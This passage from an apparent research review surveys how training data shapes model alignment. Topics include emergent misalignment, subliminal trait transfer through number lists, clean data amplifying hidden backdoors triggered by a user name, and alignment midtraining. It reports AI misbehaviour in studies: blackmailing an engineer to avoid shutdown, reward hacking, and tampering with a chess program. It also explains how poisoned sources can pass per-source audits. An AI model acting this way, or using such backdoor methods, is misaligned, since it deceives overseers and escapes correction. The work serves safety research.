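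They also found that the effect needs little bad data when no good answers are mixed in. A random 5% of the examples (295) produced about as much misalignment as the full set, but 1% (59) was not enough. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, 5% bad answers meant 300 bad answers and 5,700 correct ones, and the model gave no misaligned answers on the standard test. The comparison is rough because the models and subjects differed. But it suggests that, unlike the number of poisoned documents in the backdoor experiments, the number of bad examples is a poor guide to the effect unless we also know how many good answers in the same field were mixed in.

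It also removes an apparent reason to think that good behaviour is much easier to teach than bad. Fewer than 300 bad examples were enough to misalign Olmo 3. Wang and colleagues used 6,000 to misalign GPT-4o and fewer than 200 good ones to repair it, but they had not looked for the smallest number of bad examples that would work.

### Stopping before the damage appears

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment results largely from training for too long. They fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code, almost all with two random seeds. Only two models, of 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did so with one.

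The team saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. Across the seven runs with misalignment, this copy had learned an average of 93% of the skill of writing insecure code, and at least 90% in five of them. In one run of the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, this copy came after 8 of 40 updates, or about 1,000 examples. OpenAI does not give its customers intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so the team instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill.

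Training on reckless medical answers, by contrast, misaligned all twelve models. The misalignment appeared, on average, when they had learned only 39% of the task, and stopping training early never avoided it while keeping 90% of the skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found a similar result with risky financial advice. The better the model predicted the training answers, the more misaligned it became, and changing the learning rate schedule did not remove this link.

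Early stopping therefore works best when the bad data is far from everyday questions, which is also when misalignment is rarest. "Not significantly worse" is also a weak standard of safety, because the test used 720 answers per model and could miss a small effect. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the toxic-persona feature rose before any misbehaviour was visible. Under prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour, the early-stopped copy of the 235-billion-parameter model did about as badly as the fully trained one.

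### Different changes behind the same rate

Most of these studies sum up a model's behaviour in a single rate of misaligned answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, instead measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery, discrimination and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and left out test questions from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

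shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

which is the change as a fraction of the room left for the behaviour to get worse. If a model deceives in 50% of cases before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.2.

The usual eight questions showed fairly well how much behaviour changed overall, but not which behaviours changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 in at least one behaviour, most often deception. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of zero on the usual questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

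Domingues and colleagues also found no clear link between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The question is open because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein's link depends heavily on a few very large models.

Wang and colleagues' main repair result, near-zero misalignment after about 140 good examples, is also a single rate. That rate could fall to zero while the model remained more deceptive than it was before the bad training, and a developer would have to test for deception separately to find out.

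## Harmless-looking AI-written data and the effect of diluting it

AI-written data can change a model's behaviour even when a reader would find nothing wrong with it, unlike the insecure code and bad medical advice used in the experiments on emergent misalignment. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they call subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait of a teacher model by training on data that the teacher wrote, even though the data is unrelated to the trait.

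### How a trait passes through lists of numbers

In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told it to love owls. They asked it to continue short sequences of numbers and removed any answer that referred to this trait. They then fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without the system prompt, and it developed a preference for owls.

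Later experiments of the same design show how large the effect can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists from a copy of itself that preferred wolves. In the strongest result with Qwen's default system prompt, the share of answers about favourite animals that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. With a million lists from a teacher that preferred cats, the same model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, according to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that preferences also transfer through eight kinds of task other than number lists, though unevenly. When the teacher summarised texts, for example, the student picked up a preference for whales almost every time but never one for giraffes.

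A short calculation shows why unrelated data can carry a trait between two copies of a model. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + d, where d is a small shift that gives it the trait. Let g be the gradient of one of the model's output scores, on some input, with respect to its weights. On that input, the teacher's score differs from the student's by about g·d. If training reduces half the squared difference, one step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

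Δθ = η (g·d) g

and the movement in the direction of d is

Δθ·d = η (g·d)²

To a first approximation, imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves it where it was. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for models that start from the same weights. If they start from different weights, the argument fails because the difference between their scores no longer reflects only the trait.

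The owl-loving teacher, however, had the same weights as the student and differed only in its system prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed quantity added to the model's internal activity. Training on the lists gave the student a similar vector. When the team removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the lists lost nearly all of their effect. The team also tested preferences for 16 animals, and the preference did not transfer for the four animals where steering had no effect.

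### Which successors share a starting point

Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A successor meets their condition for such transfer if its developer fine-tunes it from the same pretrained model as the predecessor whose text it learns from, but not if the developer pretrains it from new random weights or starts from another company's model.

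Later work treats this condition as a matter of degree. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) used small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, whose pretraining differed in known ways. They fine-tuned student models on number lists from teacher models with a favourite animal, then compared them with control students. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control, and the median rise among those students.

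| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Model family, but not size | 18% | 1.9 points |

Transfer was therefore possible between different models but usually weak. Even models that began pretraining with identical weights passed on far less if they had processed the same text in a different order, so sharing the finished pretrained model matters most. The same gap appears in larger models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports that a Llama model named cats in only a few percent of its answers after training on the million lists from the cat-preferring Qwen model.

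Some successors fall between these cases because the developer continues the predecessor's pretraining instead of starting again. Tang and colleagues tested this by using different checkpoints of one pretraining run as teacher and student. Transfer from a late checkpoint was generally stronger when the student had been pretrained for longer. In one model, a teacher made from the checkpoint at 85,000 steps affected students that started from later checkpoints more than one that started from the same checkpoint. Further pretraining may thus leave a successor just as open to its predecessor's traits, or more so, although the evidence comes from very small models.

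The condition matters less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In a second set of experiments by Tang and colleagues, the students wrote the text themselves and learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and a few hundred texts, reused many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. Part of the reason is that the teacher gave words for its favourite animal a higher probability even where they did not appear. The transfer fell sharply when the team left animal names out of the calculation. DeepSeek used the same kind of signal to merge its specialist models.

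### Values, and doubts about realistic training

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether number lists could pass on a tendency to cheat, which is closer to a value than a favourite animal is. They steered a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to tamper with a chess program instead of playing fairly, then had it write 100,000 number lists. Student models trained on its probabilities for those lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the tendency.

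The same team transferred a backdoor that made the model answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name. Training on 90,000 lists with the teacher's probabilities produced French in 23.5% of answers to such prompts. When the training used only the lists, the first French answers appeared after about 3.4 million examples. A developer who trains on another model's text without its probabilities therefore seems less exposed to complex traits.

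Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect matters in practice. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses little compute because it trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the transfer disappeared. It also depended on the student having the same system prompt in training and in the test. When they removed the prompt, the preference for wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so LoRA is not always necessary. But because the trait depends on a matching prompt, it often behaves more like a backdoor the developer planted by accident than like a disposition.

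### Clean data that creates a backdoor

If a teacher's lists carry an ordinary preference, mixing in lists from a model without it can reduce how much of the preference transfers to the student. According to Clarke and colleagues, an earlier study by Simon Schrodi and colleagues nearly eliminated the transfer by taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher. But when the teacher's lists share a feature that the clean lists lack, adding clean lists can strengthen the transfer. Clarke and colleagues call this "homeopathic learning", after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

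Their main experiment used a teacher model instructed to answer only in German. It wrote 5,000 number lists for a user who introduced himself as Michael. The team kept only lists of integers, so the data contained no German. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. A student trained on the combined lists replied in German to 72.0% of ordinary questions from Michael and to none from anyone else, although the German teacher had written less than 5% of the data.

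The team trained a student on the 5,000 lists alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the full mixture had taken, and it still never answered in German, so longer training doesn't explain the result. Nor does the small number of poisoned lists, because training on 100,000 of the German teacher's lists without any clean ones produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and highest, at 58.7%, when 30% were poisoned. A repeat with new data gave a lower peak, with a rate of 36.7% at the same share, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact height of the peak.

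The team found the same pattern in three experiments where the poisoned examples were visibly unusual. The rates in the table are for the trait under test, and all but the last row come from Qwen3-8B.

| Experiment | Trigger present, poisoned data only | Trigger present, clean data mixed in | Trigger absent, clean data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| German teacher's number lists | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
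| Outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Reward hacking | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Mislabelled digits | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The bird-name experiment builds on one by Jan Betley and colleagues, in which GPT-4.1 took on a broad nineteenth-century persona after fine-tuning on 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America*. They found a much weaker effect in open models, but the version by Clarke and colleagues, with Michael as the trigger, produced a strong effect in two small open models. With 200 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000, the rate of nineteenth-century answers was about 60% when the clean answers were modern names for the same birds and about 40% when they were other birds. It was at most 0.5% when the clean data were general instructions. The model that judged the answers was lenient. A human rater checked 220 answers that it had counted as nineteenth-century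 and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them.

The third experiment concerns a safety method called inoculation prompting. When training data contains bad behaviour, the developer adds an instruction that asks for that behaviour, in the hope that the model will connect the two and behave well without the instruction. Anthropic notes evidence that this can prevent both emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, but that the benefit sometimes shrinks with more passes through the data. In a test by Clarke and colleagues, risky financial advice made 54.0% of a student's answers misaligned. Adding an instruction to be malicious to the training examples made the bad behaviour conditional without removing it, as the rate was 11.3% without the instruction and 53.4% with it.

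The team's main test of this method used examples of reward hacking, in which the assistant games the measure used to score its work. An inoculation prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. A student trained on 970 such examples was hardly more misaligned than the original model, even when given that prompt. When only 194 of the 970 examples showed hacking and the other 776 were normal answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate of misaligned answers with the inoculation prompt more than doubled. With a similar prompt that did not describe reward hacking, the student still gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time. These rates are modest, and slightly inflated because the team reported each student at its worst point in training.

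The last experiment used a small image classifier, so the effect does not depend on language. The poisoned images were handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The team tested whether the patch would also make the classifier label a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7. It seldom did until they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. When they instead added the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the classifier labelled only 6.2% of the patched test digits as 7.

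Number lists can carry misalignment in the same way. Clarke and colleagues trained a teacher model to seek power when its user was Michael and to behave normally with others. A student trained only on 300,000 lists that the teacher had written for Michael gave him misaligned answers 13.5% of the time. This rose to 74.6% in the mixture that misaligned the student most, which was the same size but included clean lists the teacher had written for other users. When the clean lists came from the original model instead, the figure was 33.6%. About 2,000 lists for Michael, or 0.67% of the data, were enough to make every student give more misaligned answers to Michael than to anyone else.

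### Separating the task from the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with ridge regression, a method of fitting a line or plane to data that adds a penalty for large coefficients. They treat the amount of the trait in an answer as the sum of two parts. One part, t, comes from the task of writing number lists, and the other, m, comes from the name Michael. The poisoned examples contain both the task and the name, so t + m should equal 1, meaning the full trait. The clean examples contain only the task, so t should equal 0. With P poisoned and C clean examples of the same kind, the student's fit minimises

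P(1 − t − m)² + Ct² + at² + cm²

The last two terms are the penalty, which keeps the student close to the original model. The team assume that a is much smaller than c, because the network represents a whole task more strongly than a single name, so a smaller change to the model can tie the trait to the task.

For example, with a = 1, c = 9, P = 10 and no clean data, tying the trait wholly to the task (t = 1, m = 0) fits the ten examples perfectly, and so does tying it wholly to the name (t = 0, m = 1). More examples of the same kind would not distinguish the two, because the task and the name always occur together. Only the penalty differs, at 1 for the first and 9 for the second. The best compromise is t = 0.83 and m = 0.09. An ordinary question from Michael contains the name but no number list, so the student shows only 0.09 of the trait, and an observer sees nothing unusual.

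With 90 clean examples added, keeping t at 0.83 would produce a large error on each one and a total loss of more than 60. The fit therefore ties the trait to the name instead.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Part tied to the task (t) | Part tied to the name (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 90, unrelated to the task | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 90, same task | 0.05 | 0.50 |
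| 1 | 90, same task | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The clean examples contain neither the name nor any German, yet they raise the effect of the name more than fivefold. Ten times as much poison does almost nothing by itself, and a single poisoned example remains weak however much clean data surrounds it. In general,

m = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

where q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger.

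Some direct evidence supports this account. If it is right, a student trained only on poisoned lists should shift slightly towards German on every prompt, whoever the user is. Clarke and colleagues measured the students' internal activity along the direction in which a German instruction moves the original model. The student trained on poison alone shifted by 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names, too little to affect its answers. The student trained on the mixture shifted by 600 for Michael and very little for other names.

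Clarke and colleagues present the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and it gets some things wrong. When the clean prompts match exactly, the effect should peak at a poisoned share of 50%, but the measured peaks were at 30% and 35%. The formula also implies that poisoned data alone should never work. Yet after training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data, Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, answered Michael in German in about three quarters of cases. With 200,000 lists, it did so every time.

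### When clean data does not strengthen the effect

For the poison to affect the student, the poisoned prompts must have a feature that distinguishes them from the clean ones. When the team deleted the names from all the lists, German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings, including some where they had exceeded 90%. The clean data must also resemble the poisoned data. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced German answers to 0%, though replacing only half left some of the effect. In the reward-hacking experiment, general instructions raised the rate only to 9.7%, and mathematics problems did not raise it at all.

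The effect also requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 produced German in 18% of answers, and 1,500 did so in 70%. This resembles the 250-document threshold for the gibberish backdoor, but the effect of 500 poisoned lists faded once the average batch contained fewer than one of them. The 250 documents still worked when spread far more thinly than that, perhaps because each one showed the gibberish openly, while a single number list carries only a faint trace of German.

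The language models in these experiments had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, and the team used LoRA in almost all of the training. When they trained all of Gemma's weights instead, it learned the German backdoor in all nine runs but later lost it in six. They did not test pretraining or larger models.

### Checking data one source at a time

A developer who buys or generates data from several models might check each source before combining them. Reading the text would not reveal a subliminal trait, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about standard audits of training data. A more careful developer might fine-tune a test model on each source and examine its behaviour. In the German experiment, both sources would have passed this check because neither had any effect alone, and the backdoor would have appeared only in the final model.

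Clarke and colleagues suggest that this could happen by accident when a developer distils several specialised models into one, as DeepSeek did. If the coding specialist had an unwanted trait, coding could act as the trigger and the other specialists' answers as the clean data. The final model might then show the trait only when it writes code. The researchers propose removing features that identify a source, such as its templates or tags, before mixing, but have not tested this. Repeating the behavioural tests on a model trained on the full mixture, with prompts that imitate each source, would also make sense, because the backdoor had no visible effect on any other prompts.

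Applying this to mixtures of human and AI-written data is an inference, since the team did not compare the two as sources of clean data. If a model's answers carry both an unwanted trait and a recognisable feature, such as a fixed layout, human-written answers to the same requests could provide the contrast that ties the trait to that feature. The clean data doesn't have to come from the same model. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with random integers, Gemma still reached rates of 38% to 46%. On this reasoning, the human examples that best match the assistant's everyday work would also be the most likely to hide a trait from ordinary tests.

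The danger may be smaller than that for two reasons. First, human writing usually differs from a model's in style and content, which would make q low and the contrast weak. Second, if the trait is present throughout the AI-written text without any distinguishing feature, a better guide is the experiment by Schrodi and colleagues, in which 25% clean data almost stopped the transfer. But the clean data in that experiment came from a model doing the same task, and a developer who trains mostly on AI-written text is likely to have a human share much smaller than 25%.

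## One per cent of pretraining text about how AI systems behave

The experiments on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning mostly changed models in fine-tuning, where a few hundred or a few thousand examples could make behaviour better or worse. Values that a model learns in pretraining might be harder to change. In January 2026 Tice and colleagues tested whether adding text about AI systems during pretraining and midtraining could set a model's tendencies before any post-training. When about 1% of the training tokens described AI systems behaving well, the model chose the worse of two actions 9% of the time instead of 45%.

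The web contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive or kill people, in science fiction and in technical safety papers. If a prompt casts a model as an AI assistant, the model may predict that the assistant will act as those descriptions suggest. The team call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and they wanted to know whether descriptions of AI systems behaving well would have the opposite effect.

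### Four versions of one model

The team pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion. They compared four versions:

- The baseline used the web text as it was.
- For the filtered version, the team removed documents that contained terms such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that mentioned a robot or AI alongside a word such as "kills". This took out 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining text.
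- Two further versions added 5 billion tokens of AI-written documents in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. In one version the AI systems in these documents behaved well, and in the other they behaved badly.

The team based the documents on questions from the test. It first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a collection of 136 essays, blog posts and podcast transcripts, mostly about AI safety, and had it write 2,671 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, and the worse one would help an AI gain power, escape shutdown or protect its own goals. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Other models then wrote about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each question, in forms such as news articles, research papers and stories. In each document, an AI faces a similar choice,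 picks one action and has reasons for rejecting the other. Claude wrote another 1,503 questions from a textbook on AI safety, and these had no matching documents.

The table shows how often each version chose the worse action before any post-training, averaged over eight ways of presenting each question.

| Version | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
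| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing text about AI, and the benefit carried over to the textbook questions. Adding bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. It is hard to say why filtering helped, because the filter was deliberately broad and also removed neutral technical writing about machine learning. The improvement is therefore only weak evidence that stories about dangerous AI make models worse.

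The added text was only 1% of the pretraining text, but it was concentrated on particular questions. Each had about 2 million tokens, nearly five times the total length of the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Ordinary web pages seldom describe an AI deciding whether to copy itself to an outside server, so the added documents probably made up most of the training text about such choices. Poisoned documents in a backdoor attack similarly make up most of the training text that contains the trigger.

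### After post-training

All versions then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by about 260,000 preference pairs. The team also trained versions that received the documents late, either only in midtraining or in a short extra stage afterwards. That stage had 1 billion tokens, half of them from the documents. The percentages below are for questions with matching documents. The last column shows results with a system prompt instructing the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

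| Documents | When added | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| None, AI text filtered out | – | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Good | Throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good | Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Good | Extra stage only | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Bad | Throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad | Midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
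| Bad | Extra stage only | 74% | 46% | 43% |

The good examples still had a large effect after post-training. Whether midtraining alone is enough depends on when and how one measures it. Before post-training, the version with good examples only in midtraining did slightly better than the one with good examples throughout. After post-training, it kept about half of the benefit without a system prompt and about four fifths with one.

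The extra stage kept at least nine tenths of the benefit either way. It used the same 500 million tokens of documents as the midtraining version, so the number of examples can't explain the difference between the two. But the documents made up 1% of the tokens in midtraining and 50% in the extra stage, and they also came later in the extra stage. The experiment therefore does not show whether share or timing made the benefit last.

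The version with bad examples throughout surprisingly ended 8 points better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, as other researchers have reported for toxic text. This version's rate of bad choices had already fallen sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of bad documents had not changed. The team found no obvious error in the set-up, but they trained each version only once, so chance could be part of the explanation. Adding bad examples is still risky, because those that came late left the model about 10 points worse than the baseline.

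The post-training did little to teach the same behaviour as the good examples. Its safety data dealt mainly with users who ask for dangerous or toxic material, while the test covered deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. With the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", which is close to the wording used before post-training, the baseline's rate of choosing the worse action fell by just 4 percentage points, from 45% to 41%. The finished Olmo 3 model of about the same size, which had much more training overall, chose the worse action 15% of the time without a system prompt. More thorough training can therefore reach a similar score without the good examples.

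Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and the models did not drift back towards the tendencies they had before post-training. But fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports made all four main versions broadly misaligned, and none resisted consistently better than the others. The 5.5 billion tokens about well-behaved AI systems therefore did not reliably protect models against fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers.

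Training on the good examples came with a modest drop in ability. The average score on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout training and to 47% when they were added late. Some individual scores fell more. With good examples throughout, everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55% and school science from 85% to 74%. A version that combined good examples with filtering kept both of those scores but lost 11 points on school mathematics. Each version was trained only once, so it isn't clear which of these drops the documents caused.

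### How far the result reaches

The baseline's 45% may partly reflect confusion about what an AI would do. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%, and the baseline favoured one position more strongly than any other version did. The later versions with bad examples give clearer evidence, since 74% is well above chance.

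The models had also practised the test's format, because midtraining included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, which the team repeated in fine-tuning. Every version had this practice, so it does not explain the differences between them. But a model that can pick the better of two written options may still act differently when it has to generate the options itself. AI models wrote both the test and the documents, and a model could score well by recognising the style of a well-behaved AI. Still, the test seems to measure something broader than recall of the documents, because models that the team had misaligned with bad advice also did much worse on it.

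Other results suggest that the effect is fairly narrow. On a standard personality test, the added documents barely changed traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of their effect on traits such as narcissism. Fiction, including classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to feature a kind AI companion, worked much worse than the targeted documents. This may be because most of the words in a novel describe scenery and plot, or because a small model can't generalise from a friendly robot in a story to a decision about its own shutdown.

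The experiment shows the effect of a small curated share rather than a small human one, because AI models wrote all of the added documents. This cost about $500 per billion tokens. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, the good examples came to about 4 billion words. Someone writing 1,000 words a day for 250 days a year would need more than 16,000 years to write them, and about 1,500 years to write the 500 million tokens in the extra stage. People contributed mainly at an earlier step, through the writing and conversations that inspired the questions.

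### Documents about a constitution

Developers can use a short text more directly by having a model expand it. Anthropic's constitution describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had models write documents about this constitution and stories about AI characters who live up to it, then trained Claude models on both.

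The project began with a fictional test in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team think the main cause was that safety training consisted largely of ordinary conversations, while the test required the model to act on its own as an agent. In unfamiliar situations, they argue, the model fell back on what pretraining text suggests an AI would do. One piece of evidence is that in a related test, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

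Training on a large set of constitution documents and stories, followed by a small amount of general chat fine-tuning, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them (30 million tokens) to the other documents cut blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. By contrast, fiction gave poor results in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. The stories used by Kutasov and colleagues narrate the character's reasoning and inner state, which may give the model more to learn from, and their models were presumably more capable. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which features of the stories matter.

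They then trained a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning, starting from versions trained with and without the constitution documents. The versions with the documents kept their lead throughout. This is good evidence that the effects of training on documents can survive reinforcement learning, but the rewards here were for harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged.

A related experiment helps show how much text people would need to write. The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declines an unethical shortcut, in scenarios much like the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and 85 million tokens of such examples reduced it to about 1%. The team matched that with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a *user*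 faces a dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, and without it misbehaviour was 19%.

One person writing 1,000 words a day would need about nine years to write three million tokens, and a team of nine would need about one year. Human authors could produce a set of this size, but Claude wrote this one, and nobody has shown that human-written answers would work as well.

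### Animal welfare documents and ordinary fine-tuning

The gains may not last if later training is unrelated to the value. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) studies compassion for animals, which standard post-training largely ignores. This value is therefore a fairly clean test of whether a value fades even when later training doesn't oppose it.

The two researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was already an assistant. They trained one copy on about 3,000 AI-written documents, such as institutional reports, that associate concern for animals with competent decisions, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. An AI judge then scored the models on 26 questions about subjects such as farming and wildlife management. The researchers repeated the test after fine-tuning both copies on ordinary instructions.

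| Ordinary fine-tuning examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but it disappeared after training on 5,000 examples that did not mention the value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh list persistence through later fine-tuning among their contributions, but their abstract and these results suggest that the advantage does not persist.

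Both the advantage and its disappearance are hard to interpret. The model trained on documents learned from about 5.1 million tokens about compassion, and the other from only 190,000, because only the answers in its data counted towards training. With a 27-fold difference, the comparison is weak evidence about documents as a format. The second model's score also rose by 11 points during fine-tuning on unrelated instructions, so the test evidently rewards general skill at answering questions as well as compassion. This could hide some of what the first model lost or kept.

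Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out a difference that may help explain why this value faded while the effects in Tice and colleagues' models persisted. They added documents to a finished assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from models with no post-training. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning also greatly reduced compassion in another of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, which started from a model without post-training. The amount of text may also matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used five million tokens, about a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues used in their short extra stage alone. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used LoRA, and later training may overwrite its small addition to the weights more easily.

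Some of the benefit was broader and lasted longer. The model trained on animal welfare documents showed more compassion towards humans than a model trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal welfare documents did not mention humans. This difference remained after ordinary fine-tuning. Documents that tied compassion to the identity of an AI assistant also worked better than documents about animal welfare alone. This fits the account of personas in emergent misalignment research, since a model can apply a trait more widely once the trait belongs to the assistant character.

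### Reasoning training and realistic tests

Reasoning models go through long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which neither Tice and colleagues nor Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported such a test on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers midtrained one copy on good examples and another on bad ones, using 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents of each kind, about 340 million tokens. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

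On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies still ranked as expected, with the copy trained on good examples doing best and the one trained on bad examples doing worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, partly because all three copies usually chose the better action. So reasoning training had not erased the effect on questions close to the documents.

This order did not hold on more realistic tests. On five of seven conversational tests, which covered topics including deception, harmful advice and compliance with OpenAI's published rules, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored similarly. On one of the other two, which posed difficult trade-offs about human well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the copy trained on good ones. Both did at least as well as the copy without documents on all seven tests. When the models acted as agents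 in tasks that tempted them to cheat or covertly break rules, all three copies had about the same average score.

If good and bad examples help equally, the benefit can't come from imitating the AI systems in the documents. OpenAI suggests that both kinds make alignment more prominent in the model, so that later training can teach good behaviour more efficiently. This would also fit the result from Tice and colleagues, where a model given bad examples throughout pretraining ended up better than the baseline. The explanation is awkward for the idea that a small human share can hold values in place, because it would mean that the subject of the writing matters more than the values in it.

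These results conflict less with Anthropic's than they seem to. In OpenAI's seventh conversation test, a version of the blackmail scenario, the good examples did beat the bad ones. The two companies also used different material. Tice and colleagues' documents describe single decisions, while Anthropic's describe a whole character and its reasons. In reinforcement learning, Anthropic rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers to technical problems. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that midtraining may be too late.

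### Documents that guide later training

Documents might also matter more for how they affect a model's interpretation of later examples than for what they teach directly. Suppose a fine-tuning set shows an assistant turning down a bribe. The example fits both a general commitment to honesty and a rule only against bribes, so a model could learn either. Documents about the developer's principles could affect which one it learns.

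Chloe Li and colleagues tested this with a model specification, a document much like a constitution. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that midtraining on documents about the specification shaped how models generalised from later fine-tuning. A small amount of human writing could have a large influence this way, because people would need to write only the specification, and a model could write the fine-tuning examples.

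The approach depends on later examples leaving room for interpretation. Baines and colleagues summarise another study, in which Desiree Cho and colleagues found that midtraining on constitution documents helped in several settings but had weaker effects when the model had to resist pressure or conflict after fine-tuning. In Baines and colleagues' own experiments, a few fine-tuning examples that contradicted the midtraining were enough to override it.

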